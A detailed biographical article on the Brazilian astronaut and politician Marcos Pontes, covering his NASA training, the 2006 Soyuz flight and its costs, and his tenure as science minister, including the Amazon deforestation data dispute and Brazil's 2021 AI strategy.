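# Marcos Pontes: Air Force pilot, astronaut, science minister and senator

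## How did a Brazilian Air Force pilot come to train as a NASA astronaut?

Marcos Cesar Pontes (born 11 March 1963 in Bauru, São Paulo) is a Brazilian politician, engineer and former Air Force pilot who became the first Brazilian in space in March 2006. He was minister of science, technology and innovation under President Jair Bolsonaro from 1 January 2019 to 31 March 2022, and has been a senator for the state of São Paulo since 1 February 2023.

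### Air Force career

Pontes graduated from the Brazilian Air Force Academy in 1984 with a bachelor's degree in aeronautical technology. He flew jets and worked as a flight safety officer, investigating accidents and trying to prevent new ones. In 1993 he earned a second bachelor's degree, in aeronautical engineering, from the Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA), the Air Force's engineering school in São José dos Campos, according to Kennedy Space Center's profile *Marcos Pontes*. He then took the test-pilot course and tested aircraft and weapons. Sources usually put his flying time at about 2,000 hours in 25 types of aircraft.

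His last stop before NASA was the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where he earned a master's degree in systems engineering. In his thesis, *Polarization effects on infrared target contrast* (Pontes, 1998), he analysed 5,508 infrared images of a research ship in San Diego Bay. He found that a horizontal polarizing filter increased the ship's contrast with its background by 8% on average, compared with 15% in earlier measurements. He had already started work in Houston by September 1998, the date on the thesis.

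### Why Brazil had a place to fill

Brazil had no spacecraft that could carry a person, so a Brazilian who wanted to fly needed a seat on another country's vehicle. His government had to offer something in return, and it offered hardware for the International Space Station.

The two governments signed the deal in Brasília on 14 October 1997, and its full text is in the U.S. Department of State's *Implementing Arrangement Between the United States of America and Brazil* (1997). The Brazilian Space Agency (AEB), a civilian body, would build six kinds of equipment and give them to NASA. It could pass some of the work to the National Institute for Space Research (INPE). The equipment would count as part of the American contribution to the station, and Brazil, unlike Canada, Japan, Russia and the European countries, did not become a partner.

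| Equipment | Purpose | Target dates set in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Experiment Facility | Exposes experiments to open space for long periods | Delivery June 2003, launch January 2004 |
| Window Observational Research Facility, Block 2 | Runs cameras and sensors for observing the Earth | Delivery June 2003, launch January 2004 |
| ExPRESS Pallet (four units) | Holds small experiments on the outside of the station | First two units June 2001, first launch January 2002 |
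| Unpressurized Logistics Carrier (four units) | Carries cargo that can travel in a vacuum | First two units November 2000, first launch May 2001 |
| Cargo Handling Interface Assembly | Fixes cargo to the carriers so that robot arms can handle it | In step with the carriers |
| Z1 attach system | Adds mounting places on one part of the station's frame | Delivery December 2003, launch June 2004 |

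Brazil started with the ExPRESS Pallet ("Expedite the Processing of Experiments to Space Station"), so this became the most important item. The pallet is a platform that attaches to the truss, the long girder outside the living quarters, and takes up to six adapters, each of which can hold an experiment. Scientists could fit a small instrument to a standard adapter, and the pallet would connect it to the station. Besides building four pallets, Brazil owed NASA thirty adapters, a simulator, spare parts and engineering support through a working life of about ten years.

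In return, NASA gave Brazil a small part of its own share of the station. Brazil would get one locker for experiments for ten years, with the Shuttle carrying 300 pounds of Brazilian payload up and down. It would also get one adapter position outside the station for one year, 3% of the working time at the window facility (which AEB planned to use for observing Brazil) and two of the 26 trays in the Technology Experiment Facility. To run all this, Brazil could use up to 0.45% of NASA's allocation of power, data and crew time. None of these rights started until the relevant equipment was in orbit and working.

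In exchange for the hardware, NASA would also give Brazil the equivalent of one crew member for one "on-orbit increment", meaning one crew's tour on the station, which usually lasts months. NASA set no date for the tour, except that it would fall within the life of the station programme. AEB would have to pay for the astronaut's salary, medical care and training.

The governments put no price on any of this, since each side was to cover its own costs. The figure of US$120 million for Brazil's six items comes from later press reports, including one in the trade newspaper SpaceNews. In 1997 the two governments had noted that Brazilian companies would do most of the work so that they could learn from it, but an unnamed source in the SpaceNews report said most of the US$120 million would have gone abroad.

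Both governments also made their promises subject to the "availability of appropriated funds", a routine condition in agreements between space agencies. Brazil could therefore run out of money without technically breaching the agreement.

### Selection and training

On 3 October 1997, eleven days before the station deal, NASA's administrator had offered to train a Brazilian as one of the astronaut candidates of 1998. AEB chose the candidate, within limits set out in NASA and AEB's training agreement (1998). A candidate needed a degree in engineering, science or mathematics, at least three years of professional experience (a master's degree counted for one of them), fluent English and a pass in NASA's medical examination. Flying hours were not among the minimum requirements, because a mission specialist runs the equipment and experiments on a Shuttle flight rather than piloting the Shuttle.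 But NASA did suggest looking for people who had worked under stress and danger, such as in military service or hazardous testing. Pontes, a test pilot with two engineering degrees, fitted that description.

AEB selected Pontes on 18 June 1998, according to Spacefacts' *Biographies of International Astronauts*. He began training at the Johnson Space Center in Houston that August. Candidates were supposed to sign NASA's rules of conduct before reporting for training, but he signed them on 15 September. The rules barred him from using his position for private gain, or from appearing to. The agencies did not complete the training agreement until 19 November.

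The training had up to three stages. The first was about a year of basic training, during which the head of the Astronaut Office assessed each candidate. Although Pontes was a test pilot, the course would not qualify him for the front seat of a T-38, the jet in which NASA's astronauts train. Candidates who passed became mission specialists and moved on to advanced training, which in practice meant learning on the job, refresher courses and technical duties for the office. The last stage started only when NASA assigned someone to a crew. It covered advanced work on the Shuttle's systems, training on the flight's payloads and rehearsals with the rest of the crew. Pontes never reached that stage because NASA never assigned him to a Shuttle crew.

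AEB paid US$561,738 for the first year of Pontes's training, US$290,724 for the second and about US$277,000 for each year after that, in 1998 dollars and on top of his salary. It owed the money whether or not he flew. The payments scheduled up to December 2002 total roughly US$1.68 million, under 2% of the reported value of the hardware.

Pontes's qualification is usually dated to December 2000, but NASA (2000) had announced in April of that year that he "has completed training" and would do technical work until it assigned him to a flight. Neither date quite matches the plan, since a year of basic training that began in August 1998 should have ended around August 1999. Perhaps the April announcement referred to the coursework and the December date to his formal designation as a mission specialist.

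While he waited, Pontes worked in the Space Station Operations Branch of the Astronaut Office. He also campaigned in Brazil to get the government to finish the ExPRESS Pallet. This was unusual work for an astronaut, but his own prospects clearly depended on it to some degree. AEB could have called him home after basic training to help with the Brazilian space programme, but an astronaut who left training for a month or more had to spend another twelve months on active status in Houston before NASA would consider him for a flight.

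### Why no Shuttle seat came

The trouble started with late payments to Boeing, INPE's contractor for the pallet. SpaceDaily reported in 2004 that Brazil had fallen eight months and US$3 million behind on a US$10 million contract, after which Boeing decided to close its Brazilian office. SpaceDaily dates that decision to 1999, which is hard to reconcile with Boeing's announcement in April 2000 of a US$9.9 million contract for the pallet's preliminary design (Boeing, 2000). Either the late payments belonged to an earlier contract or the date is wrong.

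Boeing's announcement also shows how far the work had slipped. In 1997 the first pallet was planned for launch in January 2002. By April 2000 it was due on the station in late 2003, and engineers had yet to finish a preliminary design. The Unpressurized Logistics Carrier, whose first units Brazil had promised for November 2000, was now only something that future Brazilian contributions "may include". Brazil was not responsible for all of the delay. The station's assembly schedule also kept changing, and the two governments' agreement allowed delivery dates to shift with it.

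In June 2002, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, wrote to Brazil's science minister, Ronaldo Sardenberg, to ask when the pallet would arrive for a launch targeted for 2006. If Brazil could not give a date, NASA would order the equipment from American companies. Sardenberg said that a Brazilian delegation would go to the United States to try to keep Brazil in the project. The exchange appears in GEDES's *Informe Semanal Brasil 44* (2018), a digest of Brazilian press reports from 2002 that a research group at São Paulo State University later put online.

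Sardenberg replied in mid-July that the pallet would cost far more than Brazil could afford. The news site Spacetoday reported this in August under the headline *Brazil cancels plans to contribute to ISS* (2002). SpaceDaily attributes the decision to Múcio Dias, then president of AEB, who concluded that Brazil could not deliver on schedule. SpaceNews attributes it to a series of economic setbacks. These accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the budget shortfall led to the failure to deliver the hardware.

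Under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who took office in January 2003, Brazil tried to stay in the International Space Station program on a smaller scale. It planned to offer about US$8 million worth of support equipment, roughly a fifteenth of its original commitment, all funded and built in Brazil. AEB was still proposing simpler parts to NASA in the summer of 2006, according to SpaceDaily's *Brazil And NASA Reopen Talks On ISS Cooperation* (2006). In June 2007 the Brazilian foreign ministry sent the American embassy a note on the station deal, and the embassy wrote in the subject line of a cable that Brazil preferred to suspend the arrangement (Scoop, *Brazil Prefers Suspension of Iss Arrangement*, 2007).

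Meanwhile, the Space Shuttle Columbia had broken up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. NASA grounded the fleet until July 2005. On the first flight back, foam came off the fuel tank again, the fault that had led to the loss of Columbia, and NASA waited another year before the next mission.

The training agreement does not fit well with the explanation that Pontes lost his seat because Brazil did not build the pallet. In the agreement, NASA said that it intended to offer him a Shuttle flight if the schedule allowed, and that it would treat him as far as possible like an American candidate. It promised no specific mission and said it would not tie him in advance to any particular payload. SpaceDaily's account lends some support to the pallet explanation, since Brazil was originally due to finish the pallet in 2001, the same year Pontes was due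 to fly. But a flight that year would have been early, because new astronauts typically waited four to five years from the start of basic training.

Pontes therefore had two routes to space. The first was a crew place on the station, which Brazil was to earn with its hardware. Brazil lost most of its claim to that place when it gave up the pallet in 2002. The second was an ordinary Shuttle assignment, which AEB's training payments kept open but which was at NASA's discretion. The loss of the pallet probably hurt his chances there too, because NASA had agreed to consider any separate commitment to fly a Brazilian when it picked crews, and that commitment carried much less weight after 2002.

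The Columbia accident did more than the unpaid hardware to close the second route. Four to five years from August 1998 would have been between August 2002 and August 2003, and Columbia was lost in the middle of that period. The first of the 1998 class to fly on a Shuttle was Michael Fossum, in July 2006, three months after Pontes had come back from orbit. Even if Brazil had delivered every pallet on time, Pontes would most likely still have been waiting in Houston in 2005. But by not paying for the hardware, Brazil removed a good reason for NASA to pick him once flights resumed, when many of NASA's own astronauts were ahead of him in the queue.

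By then he had spent seven years in the programme, and Brazil turned to Russia for a flight. In October 2005 it signed an agreement for a seat on a Soyuz, which Spacetoday reported in *Russia to fly Brazilian astronaut* (2005).

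## What did the 2006 space flight achieve, and why was it disputed?

While the Shuttle fleet was grounded, people reached the station on the Soyuz, Russia's three-seat capsule. Two seats normally went to the station's next long-stay crew, and Russia could sell the third. AEB and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, discussed terms in Brazil on 31 August and 1 September 2005. SpaceNews reported that AEB wanted a flight in April 2006. The heads of the two agencies, Sérgio Gaudenzi and Anatoly Perminov, signed the contract in Moscow on 18 October 2005.

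AEB had two reasons to hurry. It had paid for seven years of training and, according to the Brazilian space lawyer dos Santos (2006) in *The Flight of Brazil's First Astronaut*, risked wasting the whole investment. The year 2006 also marked the centenary of the Brazilian inventor Alberto Santos-Dumont's flight in Paris in his aeroplane, the 14-bis. AEB's annual report for 2005, *Relatório do Gestor*, presents the Russian contract as a commemoration of that flight, which is why the mission was named Missão Centenário (Centenary Mission). Pontes would probably have missed the centenary year if he had stayed in the queue for the Shuttle.

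The argument that Pontes's training would have been wasted if he hadn't flown is weaker than it looks, because Brazil could not get the training money back either way, and the flight cost several times what NASA had charged for the training.

### What Brazil paid

Neither agency published the price. A Roscosmos official said in September 2005 that he could not disclose it, according to *First Brazilian Astronaut To Join Russian Space Mission* (2005), and AEB kept it secret at Roscosmos's request. Two figures circulated anyway, US$10 million and US$20 million.

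The higher figure has two separate origins. *Russia Agrees to Launch Brazil's First Astronaut to ISS* (2005) reported that Perminov gave it when he signed the contract and said the final price would depend on the flight programme. Gaudenzi said that Brazil had already spent about US$10 million on training Pontes and needed another US$10 million for the flight. The English-language magazine Brazzil added these two amounts together for its headline, *Brazil’s 20-Million-Dollar Man, Astronaut Pontes*.

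Gaudenzi's figure for the training is hard to reconcile with AEB's own accounts. The agency told dos Santos that it had paid NASA US$2,631,026 between 1998 and 2005. That excludes salary, housing and travel, but these would have had to cost about US$1 million a year to make up the difference.

US$10 million is the better-supported figure for the flight alone. Gaudenzi gave it before the flight, and Sérgio Rezende, the science minister, repeated it at a ceremony after the landing, according to *Expenses with space mission were small considering results* (Aquino, 2006), a report for the state news agency, Agência Brasil. The mission's critics used the same number. It could be somewhat low, since dos Santos found estimates of US$10 million to US$15 million in the Brazilian press.

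Even if the flight cost US$15 million, Brazil paid less than the roughly US$20 million that tourists had paid. NASA was paying US$21.8 million for an American's seat on the same spacecraft, according to *NASA makes deal for Soyuz rides* (2006), although the American was going for six months and Pontes for about a week. Brazil's price also covered Pontes's training in Russia. Brazil paid another US$214,415 for insurance against damage to third parties, while a Brazilian company insured Pontes for free because it wanted its name on the flight. If the flight cost US$10 million, the total with insurance and NASA's fees was about US$13 million, excluding Pontes's salary, his living costs and the experiments.

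### Five months in Star City

Pontes moved to Star City, the cosmonaut training centre near Moscow, in October 2005. In a 2016 interview with Pedrosa for the Brazilian news site Portal EBC, he said he had five months for a course that normally takes two years, and had to learn Russian in the first three. He had already qualified as a NASA mission specialist, so he mainly needed training on the Soyuz and the station's Russian systems.

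The preparation of the experiments was more rushed than that of the astronaut. AEB expected to finish choosing them only in January 2006, two months before launch. Jorge (2006), in *Brazil prepares for its space mission*, described the agency as "in a race against time" that month, with the equipment still to be weighed. Pontes could take up 15 kilograms of equipment and bring back 5 kilograms, and the crew would throw the rest away.

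### Ten days in space

Soyuz TMA-8 lifted off from Baikonur in Kazakhstan at 02:30 UTC on 30 March 2006, which was 11:30 pm on 29 March in Brasília. *Brazilian astronaut to spend eight days in space* (Dieguez, 2006) had given that time on the morning of 29 March. Some later accounts, including dos Santos's, put the launch on the evening of 30 March in Brazil, a day late. Pontes flew with Pavel Vinogradov of Russia and Jeffrey Williams of the United States, who were to live on the station until September.

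They docked on 1 April. Pontes ran the experiments, did some maintenance and a good deal of public relations. He talked to President Lula by video link and wore a copy of Santos-Dumont's hat for a broadcast in the inventor's honour. On 3 April he spoke by radio to João Neto, an amateur operator in the north-eastern state of Piauí. Global Voices' *Brazil* (2006), a round-up of Brazilian blogs, includes a delighted account of the contact by another radio amateur in the state.

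A Soyuz stays at the station for about six months as the crew's lifeboat, so a short-term visitor goes up with the new crew and comes home in the old crew's capsule. Pontes therefore returned on Soyuz TMA-7 with Valery Tokarev and William McArthur. They landed near Arkalyk in Kazakhstan just before midnight UTC on 8 April. He had spent 9 days, 21 hours and 17 minutes in space, including a little under eight days on the station.

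### The experiments

Six of the eight experiments came from research institutions and two from schools in São José dos Campos, where INPE has its headquarters. All used microgravity, the near-weightlessness aboard an orbiting spacecraft.

| Experiment | Proposed by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seed germination | Embrapa, the state agricultural research company | How seeds sprout in microgravity |
| DNA repair | Rio de Janeiro State University and INPE | How bacteria repair damage from cosmic radiation |
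| Enzyme kinetics | FEI, a private university | Speed of enzyme reactions that industry uses |
| Protein interaction clouds | CenPRA, a federal technology centre | How proteins interact |
| Capillary evaporator | Federal University of Santa Catarina (UFSC) | A cooling device that moves liquid without a pump |
| Miniature heat pipes | UFSC | Cooling for satellite electronics |
| Bean germination | São José dos Campos schools | The same beans sprouting in orbit and in class |
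| Chlorophyll chromatography | São José dos Campos schools | Separation of leaf pigments |

One test, apparently part of the protein experiment, used the enzyme luciferase and the substance it acts on, luciferin, which together make fireflies glow. The molecular biologist Vadim Viviani wanted images of the reaction in microgravity to see how small molecules bind to enzymes. He explained in *With feet a long way off the ground* (2006), an article in the São Paulo research foundation's magazine, Pesquisa FAPESP, that the research was also relevant to medicine. Bacteria that carry firefly genes light up, so researchers can follow an infection through a body or check whether a drug is working.

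The heat-pipe team published its results that November in UFSC's *Mini Heat Pipe (MHP)* (2006). A heat pipe is a sealed tube with a little liquid inside. The liquid boils at the hot end, the vapour travels to the cool end and condenses, and capillary action draws the liquid back along narrow grooves. Engineers use heat pipes to keep satellite electronics from overheating. The UFSC group's new design had ten copper wires bonded between two thin copper plates, and the corners beside each wire served as the grooves. It had worked in the laboratory, but gravity affects boiling and the flow of liquid, so the group needed to know whether it would work in orbit.

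Pontes's part was to turn on a switch and turn it off when a display signalled. Software ran the test four times, for at least two and a half hours each time, heating two pipes in steps up to 35 watts. One pipe held 0.5 millilitres of water and the other 0.3. Only the memory card came back to Earth. The pipes conducted heat practically as well in orbit as in the laboratory, and the one with more water had about a tenth of the thermal resistance of an empty pipe. The result is modest but clear, and useful for designing satellites.

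### Hero or hitchhiker?

On the day Pontes landed, the New York Times asked in a headline whether he was a hero or a mere "hitchhiker". Some of Brazil's best-known scientists leaned towards "hitchhiker". The physicist Rogério Cezar Cerqueira Leite told Pesquisa FAPESP that the experiments did not justify spending US$10 million. Ennio Candotti, president of the Brazilian Society for the Progress of Science, called the flight a "paid for ride" because it had created no demand for Brazilian technology. The biologist Fernando Reinach calculated that the same money could have trained almost 300 people to doctoral level in Brazil.

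Candotti was right about the seat, because the third seat on these capsules was the one Russia sold. Pontes came down in the seat that an American tourist, Gregory Olsen, had gone up in, and another paying visitor, Anousheh Ansari, came home that September in the seat Pontes had gone up in. Unlike them, Pontes had trained as a professional astronaut. Candotti slightly overstated his case on technology, because UFSC designed and built its own equipment and INPE's engineers tested it for flight. But the experiments together weighed no more than 15 kilograms, and the Russian contract gave Brazilian companies very little to do compared with the 1997 station deal, under which they were supposed to build large pieces of hardware such as the ExPRESS Pallet.

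The mission's manager, Raimundo Mussi, defended the science as a natural next step. For years AEB had offered researchers short flights on small rockets that didn't reach orbit and gave at most eight minutes of microgravity. A single heating step in UFSC's heat pipe experiment could last longer than that, so the group did need an orbital flight. It is much less clear that it needed a Brazilian astronaut, or more than a few minutes of any astronaut's time. Brazil might have got the same data by paying Russia to carry the experiment and asking a cosmonaut to switch it on. The heat pipes were only one of the eight experiments, but on this evidence Cerqueira Leite had the better argument about the science.

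Gaudenzi more or less conceded the point when he told Pesquisa FAPESP that the main gain was in marketing. Publicity had been an aim from the start. In its report for 2005, written before the launch, AEB counted more than 70 news items about the experiments and said they had been good for its image. Rezende called the flight the most important event for making Brazilian science and technology known. Lula said it would "awaken the interest of children in science", according to AFP (2006), but no one seems to have measured whether it did.

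Gaudenzi also hoped that public interest would persuade Congress to spend more on space. Rezende pointed out that the space budget had grown from US$26 million in 2002 to US$104 million in 2005, but all of that growth came before the flight. Pesquisa FAPESP attributed it to the 2003 explosion of a Brazilian satellite launcher at the Alcântara base, which killed 21 people and shocked the government into paying more attention. The growth weakens another complaint, which some bloggers also made, that Brazil's own programme needed the money. The flight cost about a tenth of the 2005 budget, while funding for the satellites and the launcher was rising. Still, a tenth of a year's budget is a lot for ten days of publicity, and the effect does not seem to have lasted. In 2016 Pontes himself told Pedrosa that the space programme fell far short of the minimum expected of a country like Brazil.

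The flight did not lead to another one. A week before the launch, Gaudenzi said that astronaut training in Brazil was on hold until the United States and Europe decided the station's future (Andrade, 2006).

### Leaving the Air Force

Three days after landing, while doctors in Star City were still monitoring him, Pontes said he would use his experience to advance the Brazilian space programme (Dieguez, 2006, *Astronaut says he will continue in space program*). On 20 April he came home to a hero's welcome, and Lula decorated him with the National Order of Merit. In May he applied to join the reserve, which ended his active service at 43.

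Many Brazilians felt cheated. As a reservist, Pontes was free to make money from his fame, and dos Santos records that people called him selfish. In Congress, deputies from both government and opposition parties complained, including Walter Pinheiro of Lula's Workers' Party. Gaudenzi was also unhappy. They had expected Pontes to train other astronauts and promote the space programme, and they wanted rules to stop state-funded expertise from going straight to the private sector.

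Pontes answered on his website that he had completed his mission, that Brazil had no other flight planned for the coming years and that his health had declined. Ten years later he told Pedrosa that he had left because of regulations and because he could be more useful as a civilian. He called the claim that he had retired to earn money from lectures slander.

The claim that there was no other flight is certainly true, and Brazil had also ruled out keeping Pontes at NASA because of the cost. But Gaudenzi was planning to take him there to discuss Brazil's future in the station programme, and Pontes could also have represented the space programme at home. Dos Santos thought Pontes had every right to leave, since the government had never required him to stay on after the flight. That seems fair, and it puts much of the blame on the officials who spent about US$13 million without asking for a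 period of service in return.

In 2006 military prosecutors also looked into whether Pontes had broken Article 204 of the Military Penal Code, which bars active-duty officers from commercial activity. The inquiry concerned a website, run by his press officer, that had sold T-shirts and caps with his image since 2002. Pontes denied being a partner in the business. In 2017 The Intercept Brasil published documents that it said showed otherwise. The time limit for prosecution had expired by then, and in August 2018 Justice Rosa Weber of the Supreme Court shelved the remaining appeal, which closed the case.

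### Civilian work

Pontes spent the next twelve years as a motivational speaker, author and promoter of technical education, and campaigned in two elections towards the end of that period. His books include *É Possível!* (It's Possible!, 2010), on making dreams come true, and *Missão Cumprida* (Mission Accomplished, 2011), a 561-page account of the flight. He also wrote two shorter books, *O Menino do Espaço* (The Space Boy, 2012) and *Caminhando com Gagarin* (Walking with Gagarin, 2015). He became an ambassador for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, a title still listed in his Senate office's short CV, *Currículo Resumido* (2024). WorldSkills, which runs international competitions in skilled trades, made him an ambassador for vocational education in 2008.

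In 2010 he set up a foundation in his name to promote science, education and the space sector. He also opened a space tourism agency, and one of its clients, the São Paulo executive Bernardo Hartogs, planned to fly with Virgin Galactic. Pontes told Pedrosa that such a customer would not count as the second Brazilian astronaut, because that title required the two-year course at NASA or Star City and formal recognition from NASA or Roscosmos.

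## What did he do as science minister from 2019 to 2022?

Pontes first ran for office in 2014, when he stood for one of São Paulo's seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. He lost, with 43,707 votes (0.21% of the total). In 2018 he ran as second alternate to Major Olímpio, a retired police officer in Jair Bolsonaro's party who was standing for the Brazilian Senate. Each Senate candidate runs with two alternates (suplentes), who take the seat in turn if it falls vacant. Olímpio won with just over nine million votes. When he died of COVID-19 in March 2021, the first alternate, Alexandre Giordano, took the seat.

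Bolsonaro won the presidency on 28 October 2018 and named Pontes as science minister three days later. Some scientists hoped that Pontes, whom most Brazilians knew from his 2006 flight, would get science more attention. Others pointed out that he was not an active researcher and had little experience of the political bargaining that a minister with a small budget has to do.

The ministry paid for research grants through the national research council, CNPq. It also oversaw INPE and AEB, the agency that had sent Pontes into space. At first the ministry was also responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and the post office, but in June 2020 Bolsonaro moved these to a new Ministry of Communications. Pontes kept the smaller Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI).

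### The Amazon data

INPE watches the Amazon with two satellite systems. DETER sends inspectors quick alerts so they can catch illegal clearing in progress. PRODES uses more detailed images to calculate the area cleared in each year ending in July. In June 2019 DETER alerts covered 88% more forest than in June 2018. On 19 July Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that INPE's figures were lies and suggested that its director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for an NGO. Galvão called the president's behaviour "pusillanimous and cowardly" and refused to resign.

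Pontes sided with the president, though he said he did not believe the data were false. He said he shared "the strangeness expressed by our President Bolsonaro" about the figures and called Galvão in to explain them and his conduct in the media. Directors of the ministry's other research centres asked Pontes to intercede for Galvão, but he did not. After meeting Pontes on 2 August, Galvão announced that he was leaving his post because his remarks about the president had made his position impossible. An Air Force officer, Darcton Policarpo Damião, took over as interim director.

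The government objected that DETER is a poor tool for comparing months, because clouds can hide clearing in one month that then shows up in the next. This is true, but the effect mostly evens out over a year. The final PRODES figure for the year to July 2019 was 10,129 square kilometres, 34% more than the year before and the most since 2008. The DETER alerts for the same twelve months added up to only about 6,800 square kilometres, so if anything they had understated the deforestation.

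Bolsonaro started the quarrel by accusing Galvão of publishing lies. Pontes did not believe the accusation, but he removed Galvão without defending him against it. Pontes's defenders could say that no minister can keep an official who calls the president a coward, though Galvão said this only after Bolsonaro had accused him. INPE kept publishing deforestation figures, and Pontes attended the announcement of the preliminary PRODES figure that November. INPE dated its 2021 annual report, which showed a 22% rise in deforestation, 27 October, but the government released it only on 18 November, after the UN climate conference in Glasgow had ended.

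### The nitazoxanide trial

In April 2020 Pontes announced that researchers at a laboratory his ministry funded had found a drug that was 94% effective against the new coronavirus in infected cells. He withheld the name of the drug, nitazoxanide, a cheap treatment for intestinal parasites, so that people would not rush to buy it. Many drugs stop a virus in laboratory tests but fail in patients, so the ministry paid for a clinical trial, led by Patricia Rocco of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

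The trial was well designed. Doctors recruited adults with early symptoms such as fever, a dry cough or fatigue, who were randomly assigned to nitazoxanide or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which. The patients took 500 milligrams three times a day for five days. The researchers screened 1,575 people between June and August 2020 and analyzed the results for 392 who had tested positive, 194 on the drug and 198 on the placebo.

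Pontes presented the result at a ceremony with Bolsonaro on 19 October 2020. He said the drug had been proved to reduce the viral load, the amount of virus in the body, when patients took it early. He gave no figures because, he said, a journal had to publish them first. The bar chart in the ministry's video turned out to come from a stock-image library. Scientists objected that he had announced a treatment without data that anyone could check.

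Rocco's team posted the data a few days later and then published them in the *European Respiratory Journal*. The trial mainly tested whether the drug cleared up symptoms, and after five days there was no difference between the two groups. The drug did affect the virus, with 29.9% of the patients on nitazoxanide testing negative by the end of treatment, against 18.2% on the placebo, and viral load falling by 55%, against 45%. A lower viral load might in principle make patients less infectious. Pontes's statement was accurate but incomplete, because he announced a secondary result as a success and left out that the drug had failed on the main one. The trial was also too small, and its patients too mildly ill, to show whether nitazoxanide kept people out of hospital.

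### The science budget

Pontes recalled in a ministry bulletin, MCTI (2021), that he had inherited only enough money to pay CNPq's research grants until August 2019. He said he had found the rest and kept all 85,000 grants. By December 2021 the ministry was paying January's grants in advance. This was a real achievement in a government that was cutting elsewhere, but he left out that CNPq stopped awarding new grants for a time in August 2019. The monthly amount of a master's or doctoral grant also stayed at its 2013 level, so inflation reduced its real value every year.

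A longer-running problem was the national science fund, FNDCT, which gets its money mainly from levies on industries such as oil and electricity. Governments had been freezing most of the fund to meet their budget targets. At the end of 2020 Congress passed a bill to ban this, with Pontes's support. Bolsonaro signed the law in January 2021 but vetoed the ban, and Congress overturned the veto in March. The law is probably the most lasting gain for Brazilian science from these years, although Congress and the scientific societies deserve more of the credit than Pontes does.

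In October 2021 Congress was about to approve an extra R$690 million for the ministry. At the last moment the economy minister, Paulo Guedes, asked Congress to give most of the money to other ministries, and it agreed. Pontes's ministry lost about R$600 million (roughly US$110 million), including money that CNPq needed for research projects. The new law was little help because it stopped the government from freezing money already in the fund's budget, and Congress had not yet approved this addition.

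Pontes said the cuts had caught him by surprise. He complained on Twitter of a "lack of consideration" and called them mistaken and illogical. Bolsonaro's ministers rarely attacked their own government's decisions so openly, and scientists who had criticised Pontes over INPE agreed with him this time. Guedes had not warned him about the cuts, which also showed how little influence Pontes had in the cabinet.

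### Alcântara and the Moon

On 18 March 2019, during Bolsonaro's visit to President Donald Trump in Washington, Pontes was one of the signatories of an agreement to protect American technology at Alcântara, Brazil's launch site on the northern coast. The site is only about two degrees from the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket the most help. But most satellites contain American parts, and the United States would not allow those satellites at the site without guarantees that nobody would copy the technology. An earlier agreement, signed in 2000, had stalled in the Brazilian Congress. Congress approved the new one in autumn 2019, and it came into force that December.

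Under the agreement, only people authorised by the United States may enter areas where American equipment is kept. Brazil may spend the launch fees on its space programme, but not on rockets powerful enough to count as long-range missiles under international export rules. Opponents saw both conditions as a loss of sovereignty. Pontes told Congress that these were ordinary protections for another country's technology and that Brazil would keep control of the base.

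The quilombolas who live around the site, descendants of people who had escaped slavery, raised a harder objection. The Air Force had already moved more than 300 of their families in the 1980s. The agreement did not extend the base, but in March 2020 a government committee approved moving about 800 more families. A federal judge suspended the plan in May.

The business has come slowly. The South Korean company Innospace flew a suborbital test rocket from Alcântara in March 2023, and its first attempt to reach orbit from there failed in December 2025. Still, no foreign company with American parts in its rocket or satellites could have launched there without an agreement of this kind.

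On 15 June 2021 Pontes signed the Artemis Accords for Brazil, the first country in Latin America to join. The accords are principles that the United States drew up for civilian exploration of the Moon and beyond, and they are not legally binding. They include openness about plans, sharing of scientific data and help for astronauts in distress. Brazil had failed to deliver the hardware it promised in 1997 for the space station. When it joined the accords, it promised no hardware and got no seat for an astronaut.

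### The artificial intelligence strategy

Pontes talked about a national policy on artificial intelligence while his ministry still included communications. "There is no turning back," he said, according to The Rio Times. "We have to keep up and be leading players in technology." He wanted guidelines by the end of that year and eight AI research laboratories in partnership with FAPESP, São Paulo's research foundation. The ministry did not issue the guidelines, called the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), until 6 April 2021. It replaced the text with a revised version in July (MCTI, 2021).

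*Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (MCTI, 2021) describes how the ministry wrote its artificial intelligence strategy. The ministry hired a consultant through a UNESCO project, sent a questionnaire to researchers and compared other countries' plans. An online consultation from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020 received about 1,000 contributions. Several of the civil servants drafting the document then moved to the new Ministry of Communications, which is why the federal audit court, TCU, later had trouble getting information about the strategy.

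The strategy has nine themes. Three apply to every use of AI: law and ethics, governance, and international relations. The other six are education, training for workers, research and start-ups, industry, public services, and public security. The ministry listed 73 actions under these themes. It wanted Brazil to catch up, having counted 26 AI start-ups there in 2018, against 1,393 in the United States.

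On ethics, the ministry adopted the five AI principles of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that Brazil was trying to join. They cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The ministry added that AI should not create or reinforce prejudice, and that whoever builds or uses a system should answer for how it works. One of its more practical ideas was to set requirements through public purchasing. For instance, a public body buying facial recognition software could require a false-match rate below a certain limit, though the ministry did not propose one.

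It judged risk by how much harm a wrong decision could do. A person has to be able to step in if a facial recognition system at the border wrongly stops a traveller, but probably nobody needs to do anything if a screen in a shop takes a young professional for a pensioner and shows the wrong advertisement. It therefore held that rules should be proportionate to the risk and apply to specific uses. The ministry also wanted people to get a meaningful explanation of automated decisions, but it warned that disclosing too much about an algorithm could confuse them and give away trade secrets.

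The ministry opposed a general AI law for the time being. Brazil's data protection law had only recently come into force and already let people ask for a review of fully automated decisions that affected them. The ministry wanted to study the effects of AI sector by sector first and avoid rules that might "unnecessarily limit innovation". This was defensible in 2021, when the European Union was still discussing its own AI law, but it left the subject to Congress, where the Senate later wrote a much more demanding bill.

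The best-known critic was Eduardo Magrani, a lawyer and Harvard affiliate. Paiva (2021), in *A EBIA é uma estratégia sem estratégia, diz Eduardo Magrani*, interviewed him nine days after the launch. Magrani called the document a "strategy without strategy", a collage of foreign ideas that named no responsible bodies and no budget. He said it left companies and universities to take the lead and did not explain what the government would do. He also said anyone could have written the ethics part after watching a Netflix documentary. He complained that the consultation had opened just before the Christmas holidays and that the ministry never told contributors what it had done with their suggestions.

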